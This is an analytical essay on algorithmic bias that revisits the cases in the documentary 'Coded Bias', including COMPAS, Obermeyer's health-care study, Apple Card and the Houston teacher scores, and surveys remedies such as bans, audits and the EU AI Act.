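The risk of wrongful arrest may now be greater when police run facial recognition searches after a crime, using a picture from a security camera or phone. Britain's police inspectorate warned in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that the software wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, adds that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred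 or showed several faces.

### Risk scores and two kinds of fairness

A news clip in the film reports that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that a risk score used in courts was racially biased. The tool was COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race.

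For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those not charged again, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk.

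The film leaves out Northpointe's reply. The company argued that a judge who sees a high score needs to know how often such scores turn out to be right, and that on this measure the tool treated both groups alike. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of the Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, and 59 percent of the white ones. Both sides had their numbers right. They were using different definitions of fairness, and those definitions conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Imagine a tool that scores 1,000 people in each of two groups:

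| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Share of wrong flags | 150 of 500 = 30% | 75 of 250 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 75 of 750 = 10% |

The tool flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. But people in group A who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B who will not.

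Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this is unavoidable. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders that the tool catches, and *w* the share of wrong flags. In a group of *N* people there are *Npt* correct flags, and so *Npt* × *w*/(1 − *w*) wrong ones. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives

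false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

If *t* and *w* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags. A designer can equalize the rates only by letting *t* or *w* differ between the groups. If group A's rate were lowered to 10 percent and flags stayed equally reliable for both groups, the tool would wrongly flag 50 people in group A and correctly flag about 117. It would then catch 23 percent of group A's reoffenders, compared with 70 percent of group B's. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

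ProPublica's figures therefore do not by themselves show a defect that Northpointe could have fixed. They do show who is harmed by the errors, and a court may reasonably decide that people who will not reoffend deserve equal treatment even if the tool becomes less useful. Northpointe's defense is also weakened because the data record arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating the danger from Black people.

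In the case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not let them determine a sentence. Two years later, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people recruited online who read a short description of each defendant. A formula that used only age and number of past convictions also did as well as COMPAS. These findings are arguably more damaging than the dispute over fairness, since they leave little reason to accept a proprietary score.

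### LaTonya Myers

The film turns from ProPublica's findings to LaTonya Myers, who was on probation in Philadelphia. She had been home for four years, had a job, and had just received commendations from the city council and the mayor. She then learned that she had been rated high risk and had to report every week. She asked her probation officer whether the algorithm could take anything positive into account, and the officer said no.

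The film doesn't name the tool that scored Myers. It was almost certainly not COMPAS, although a viewer could easily conclude that it was. Philadelphia's probation department used a model it had developed with Richard Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania. The model sorted people into high, medium and low risk, the same three levels that Myers's companion describes in the film. Myers's score also didn't come from the Pennsylvania sentencing tool in an earlier news clip, which was for judges.

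What is known about the Philadelphia model supports her complaint. The version that Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt described in 2012 drew on existing databases, mainly for age and criminal record, so a job or a mayor's citation could not have helped her. It is harder to say whether the label was wrong, because a forecast that 30 in 100 such people will commit a serious crime can be accurate even if she never commits one.

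Her companion points out that weekly reporting could have made her lose the job and so become the risk she had been rated. Hyatt and Barnes tested intensive supervision in Philadelphia by randomly assigning high-risk probationers to it or to ordinary supervision. After a year the two groups had committed new offenses at similar rates, but those under intensive supervision had broken its rules, absconded and gone to jail more often. The experiment gives much stronger evidence than one person's story does that a high-risk label can do harm without making anyone safer.

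### Amazon's hiring tool

In the PBS captions, a speaker says that Amazon's experimental recruiting model "rejected all résumés from women." Reuters, which broke the story in October 2018, had described a less drastic bias. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. The programs were based on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015, the team had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs that were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed".

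Amazon's software penalized some words, which is far less than rejecting every woman, and recruiters could ignore its ratings. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not deny that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown how many women, if any, lost a job or an interview because of the tool.

The case is still an excellent example of the mechanism, though. The program learned to prefer men from a record of the company's past applicants, without anyone telling it to. Engineers made it ignore the offending words, but they could not be sure that it would not find others. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the software had also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs.

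### Spending in place of illness

The film gives the health-care example a few seconds, in a news clip about a UnitedHealth algorithm that favored healthier white patients over sicker Black ones. It deserved more time because it is the best-supported case. Hospitals used the software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues obtained the software's scores and the medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify them automatically, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

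The software was built to predict future medical spending. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But spending was a poor proxy for illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. As a result, the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

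Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if equally sick patients had equal chances of qualifying. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as spending, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the patients left out became sicker as a result, but the argument that they were harmed is strong because hospitals run these programs expecting them to help.

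### Apple Card

The film reports that Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, got ten times his wife's credit limit on the company's new card, although they had no separate accounts or assets. David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, had complained that his limit was 20 times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its findings on March 23, 2021, the day after PBS broadcast the film.

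The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit records had received similar terms. Spouses who share all their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one holds the mortgage and the other is only an authorized user of a credit card. The department also criticized poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left applicants guessing at the reasons for credit decisions.

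The film took its account from a news report made before the investigation had finished, but viewers today should not take it as a case of proven discrimination. The finding does not clear credit scoring in general, however, because it rests on comparing women with men who have similar credit records. If past inequality has left many women with thinner records, a bank that applies the same rule to everyone will still offer them less. The department made a related point when it called for stronger and more modern lending laws.

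### From cases to causes and rates

Wozniak could compare only two credit limits, while the regulator had the bank's data on hundreds of thousands of people. Obermeyer and colleagues could likewise trace the cause of the hospital bias because they had the software's scores, the spending it was built to predict and the illnesses it should have predicted. Most people who suspect an algorithm of bias have only its output, and unequal outputs can come from bad data, a bad proxy, a real difference between groups or the people who use the algorithm.

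Counting known cases does not show how common algorithmic harm is. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that the public encounters, and 21 of the audits dealt mainly with discrimination. Bandy rightly calls the audits substantial evidence that algorithms do harm in real systems. But researchers tend to audit systems they already suspect and can access, and Bandy selected studies that looked for problematic behavior. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of all systems in use, including those nobody has complained about, and no one has a list of them to sample from.

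## Secrecy, power and the call for regulation

New York's regulator could investigate the Apple Card because the bank had to hand over its records. Houston's teachers had no such help and could not see how a computer had arrived at their scores. Neither could the school district that used them to judge the teachers.

### The Houston scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly on their pupils' standardized test results, which made up half of the rating for most of that time. The district bought the teachers' scores from the software company SAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS compared the average growth in the test results of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure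 of how much the difference may vary by chance. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories.

Suppose two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of the expected growth. If the standard error is 1.6 for one teacher and 1.4 for the other, their scores are −1.9 and −2.1, and only the second teacher lands in the lowest category. That teacher could lose their job, because in 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it considered ineffective, but only 20 to 25 percent of them left each year.

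SAS treated its formulas and software as trade secrets, and the district never checked the results. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher would get. The district would not promptly correct even the mistakes it knew about, because SAS would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at a cost, and every other teacher's score might have changed.

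In the film, O'Neil says a judge found that the teachers' due process rights had been violated, but the ruling did not go that far. The district had asked the judge, Stephen Smith, to decide the case in its favor without a trial, and Smith refused on one claim. That claim rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Smith relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. He agreed that the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and wrote that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation." The district would have had a hard time at trial after that, but it settled in October 2017, so no court made a final finding that it had violated the teachers' rights.

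The settlement gave the teachers most of what they wanted. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss anyone who could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. Santos was still teaching sixth grade.

Kantayya leaves out the claims that the teachers lost. They had also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, but Smith rejected this because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools." One of the teachers' own experts had conceded that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between the scores and a teacher's effect on test results. The court therefore would not remedy Santos's main grievance in the film, that a formula overrode years of excellent evaluations. On Smith's reasoning, a district could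 probably keep using a mediocre formula if it published every detail of it.

O'Neil asks why the due process argument has not spread to other unexplained algorithms that matter. The main reason is that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments and "not purely private conduct," as Open Casebook's *The State Action Doctrine* puts it. A credit card company can therefore be far more secretive than a school district, unless some other law stops it. A due process claim also requires that a person stand to lose something that counts as liberty or property. Houston's teachers could point to their contracts, which a rejected job applicant does not have.

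People have made similar claims against other government software. In a lawsuit that began in 2015, Michigan residents alleged that the state used an automated system called MIDAS to falsely charge thousands of them with unemployment fraud and seize their pay and tax refunds without due process (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, 2024).

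Governments often buy such systems from companies and then say they cannot answer for what they do not understand. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) argues that courts should therefore hold some vendors to the Constitution too. Courts already treat a private party as part of the state if it performs a function that traditionally only the state performs, if the state compels its conduct, or if the two act jointly. Crawford and Schultz reason that a company selling risk scores supplies the logic of the decision, not just a tool like a word processor. Joint action looks like the most promising route, since governments have never been the only ones to score people. The Houston teachers did not need to sue SAS, because Smith considered it enough to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. But that remedy protects people in only one district at a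 time, and the vendor can still sell the same scores elsewhere.

Legislators have to create the right to an explanation from private companies. American lenders must already give their reasons for refusing credit. O'Neil's example in the film is harder to cover with such a rule, because people who never receive a credit card offer have no refusal to ask about.

### Who gets watched first

Eubanks claims that the most invasive tools go to poor and working-class communities first and spread to others if they work. The film illustrates this with Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of 700 rent-stabilized apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 its owner, Robert Nelson, applied to install facial recognition at the entrances. Management already used camera footage against tenants, sending them photographs of themselves, circled and annotated, after minor infractions. One tenant asks in the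 film why Nelson did not start with his building in Lower Manhattan, where people paid about $5,000 a month.

More than 130 tenants filed a legal objection in May 2019, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019). That November, Nelson turned up unexpectedly at a tenants' meeting and said he was dropping the plan. According to Gothamist, the tenants had a formal way to object because their apartments were rent-regulated, so the landlord needed the state's permission to change the entry system. Tenants paying market rents in Manhattan would not have had this procedure.

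Later reporting from New York does not support Eubanks's order of events. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, found that landlords had mostly installed facial recognition in upscale buildings. A 42-story tower in the Financial District advertises that residents can enter "effortlessly." Owners of three lower-income complexes, including Atlantic Plaza Towers, tried to install it but gave up after tenants organized. The evidence is incomplete because the city keeps no register of such systems, and a landlord who wants to catch tenants breaking rules has no reason to advertise one. Erin McElroy, a researcher Guerrero quotes, thinks there are very likely more cases in poorer buildings.

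A different version of Eubanks's claim seems more plausible, namely that landlords use the same technology differently on rich and poor tenants. Well-off tenants get doors that open automatically, while the tenants' lawyer at Atlantic Plaza Towers feared that surveillance would help evict people from rent-regulated apartments. In GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a federal audit, officials from all ten public housing agencies interviewed said facial recognition could improve safety. All ten also wanted clearer federal direction on using it, since the existing guidance did not cover matters such as sharing data with the police. The sample was small and not representative, and the agencies are themselves landlords.

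### Facebook and close elections

Tufekci's claim that Facebook could swing an election rests on an experiment by the company and researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published in Nature in 2012. On the day of the congressional elections, they divided adult American users into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, an "I Voted" button and photographs of up to six friends. About 611,000 saw the reminder without photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then compared some of the users with public voting records. *Yahtzee* describes the procedure they used, which kept individuals anonymous.

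Users who saw their friends' photographs were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The reminder without photographs had no measurable effect. The researchers cautiously estimated that the photographs added about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through influence between friends. So most of the 300,000 votes in the film's account came from the indirect effect, which is harder to measure. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found that voting increased.

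How far extra voters shift a result depends on how they split. If *V* extra people vote and a share *s* of them choose one candidate, that candidate's lead grows by

*Vs* − *V*(1 − *s*) = *V*(2*s* − 1).

With an even split, *s* is 0.5 and the lead does not change at all. If 52 percent of 300,000 extra voters favor one candidate, the lead grows by 12,000 across the whole country. To gain more, Facebook would have to aim the message at one side's supporters. (A message to everyone could still help one party a little if Facebook's users lean toward it.)

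About 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 election. These states have roughly 9 percent of the US population, so about 27,000 of the 300,000 extra voters would have been there. If Facebook had shown the message only to one candidate's supporters, about half of its users, the gain would have been around 13,500 votes. A message as effective as the one in 2010 would therefore not have reversed the result, even if targeted this way. Florida in 2000 is a better example for Tufekci. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and the same calculation gives about 9,000 extra votes there.

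Tufekci also worries about experiments that Facebook might not disclose. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) reports that Facebook employees published another experiment in 2014, on whether emotional posts changed users' moods, and that it drew strong criticism. The paper's authors know of no major platform that has admitted to anything similar since. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies stopped such experiments or learned not to publish them.

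### Scores in China and the United States

A speaker in the film says that each Chinese citizen has a social credit score, which falls if they criticize the Communist Party and affects the scores of their friends and family. In an interview with Shah, Kantayya credits O'Neil with calling this "algorithmic obedience training." Webb adds that Americans are scored all the time too, and that the main difference is that China is open about it.

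Scholars of social credit, such as Jeremy Daum at Yale and Vincent Brussee, who has written a book about it, describe a much less unified system. China has no national score for each citizen. It has government blacklists, records of whether companies follow regulations, and local trials in which some cities gave residents points. The best-known blacklist names people who have not obeyed court judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt, and keeps them off planes and high-speed trains. Much of this is ordinary record-keeping with little AI. The young woman in the film who praises credit scores lives in Hangzhou, according to TNW. She may well mean Sesame Credit, a commercial score from Ant, a payments company based there.

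The film's claims about surveillance are better supported. Webb says people in China must submit to facial recognition to get internet service, and since December 2019 phone companies there have had to scan the face of anyone registering a new number. But the harshest system, in Xinjiang, was not transparent. Police there used a program that flagged Uyghurs and other Muslims for behavior as ordinary as using too much electricity. Human Rights Watch learned how it worked by reverse-engineering a police app, and published its findings in 2019. China publishes its court blacklist but keeps its political policing largely secret, so Webb's contrast does not hold for the systems that do the most harm.

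She is right that scores affect Americans' lives. Companies that screen tenants for landlords sometimes reduce a person's history to a score or a recommendation. GAO reports that a federal agency received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and that about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. Because of a wrong entry, someone can lose a home in the United States or be refused a train ticket in China. Still, American companies keep separate scores for separate purposes, and federal law requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to tell them so. Neither protection does much to help someone the police have already singled out.

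### Four remedies

Kantayya's speakers propose four kinds of remedy, each with its own premise:

| Remedy | Premise | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Errors fall unequally on different groups | Accurate systems still enable surveillance |
| Approval before release | Sellers should prove that a system is safe and fair | Buyers can misuse an approved system |
| Data rights | People should control their data and know the reasons for decisions | Many people cannot afford to refuse consent |
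| Bans | Some uses are harmful even without errors | Other scoring software remains in use |

Fixing the bias in facial recognition can weaken the case for banning it. A news clip in the film reports that Oakland banned police from using the technology because it discriminates against minorities. If that is the only reason for a ban, it no longer applies once a company sells software that works equally well on everyone. The Brooklyn tenants' objection would still apply, because they did not want their landlord to track them at all.

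Both arguments came up when Buolamwini testified to the House Oversight Committee on May 22, 2019. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, asked whom the software worked best on, and Buolamwini said white men. Jim Jordan, a Republican, was alarmed that the FBI could search driver's license photographs from a reported 18 states without any elected official having approved it. He called for a "time-out." A pause did not require the two sides to agree on what should follow, so it appealed both to supporters of repair, who could use the time to write accuracy standards, and to opponents of surveillance, who could hope it would become permanent.

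Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, shows why better accuracy would not satisfy the second group. Its owner uses facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing him, and a more accurate system would only identify them more reliably. The case also complicates the view that surveillance reaches the poor first, because its targets are lawyers. In June 2026, Guerrero reports, hackers published records stolen from the arena, including facial recognition data and surveillance logs covering up to 26 million visitors. Shelby goes beyond regulating such uses and asks whether some technologies should exist at all. That question is much easier to apply to a tool built only for mass surveillance than to software that can unlock its owner's phone or identify strangers in a crowd, depending on who runs it.

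O'Neil's "FDA for algorithms," named after the US agency that approves drugs, would require sellers to show that a system is legal and fair before they release it. Kantayya told Stanford HAI, "Having an FDA doesn't mean I don't like food." Such an agency would help with secrecy because it could inspect a trade secret without publishing it. But unlike a drug, software can change after approval, because developers update it and buyers choose its settings. The agency would also have to decide what counts as fair, and the dispute over COMPAS showed that no calculation can settle that.

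Mind Matters' *How Toxic Bias Infiltrates Computer Code*, a largely favorable review, accepts prior approval for government algorithms but doubts that private ones should need it. It argues that approval could make people overconfident, because no algorithm can be free of bias. That risk is real, but it is just as great with government software and so cannot justify the distinction. The review also uses "bias" in two senses. Every machine-learning program needs bias in the technical sense, a built-in preference for certain patterns, to generalize from its examples, but it does not have to discriminate against women. The review's concern for companies' freedom is a better reason to treat private algorithms differently, though the review concedes that people cannot easily avoid the largest technology companies.

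### What companies and governments did

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law was in place. Kantayya credited the auditors and the protesters. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. But specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC made no such promises, and in 2023 IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would include face matching.

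Bans on facial recognition have had a mixed record. San Francisco passed the first city ban, but it covers only city agencies, so it would not have stopped a landlord like Nelson. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 and banned the technology in shops and other private businesses open to the public. New Orleans banned police use that year but relaxed the ban in 2022. Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with rules permitting it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them. In 2025 the Post found that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, despite the city's remaining limits.

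New York City regulated landlords instead of banning the technology. In April 2021, its council passed a law restricting what landlords may collect through keyless entry systems, according to Biometric Update's *Another hyper-focused biometric privacy law*. A bill to ban biometric recognition of tenants followed in January 2026, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026) lists it as held over in committee. A companion bill on businesses had the support of 26 of the 51 council members in August.

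The European Union has combined all four remedies. Its data protection law, the GDPR, already gave people rights over automated decisions, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court strengthened them. A private Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because of a credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, which is the right O'Neil wanted. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim.

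The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has since February 2025 banned certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted collection of face pictures from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Software used for hiring, credit and policing will have to meet requirements on data quality, testing and human oversight. These requirements come closest to the FDA for algorithms that O'Neil wants, although companies will mostly assess themselves. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such uses.

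New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

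Congress has not passed a law on facial recognition, so Americans' protection depends on where they live and on older laws. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used its general powers over unfair business practices to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to disclose its use. From January 2027, California's rules will give people notice of many important automated decisions and, in some cases, a way to opt out. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026 before the original took effect.

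The newest federal measure is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor with access to a company's systems could find faults that Buolamwini and Raji could not see from outside. But Buolamwini and Raji did not work for Amazon, so the company could not stop them from publishing, though it could dispute their results.
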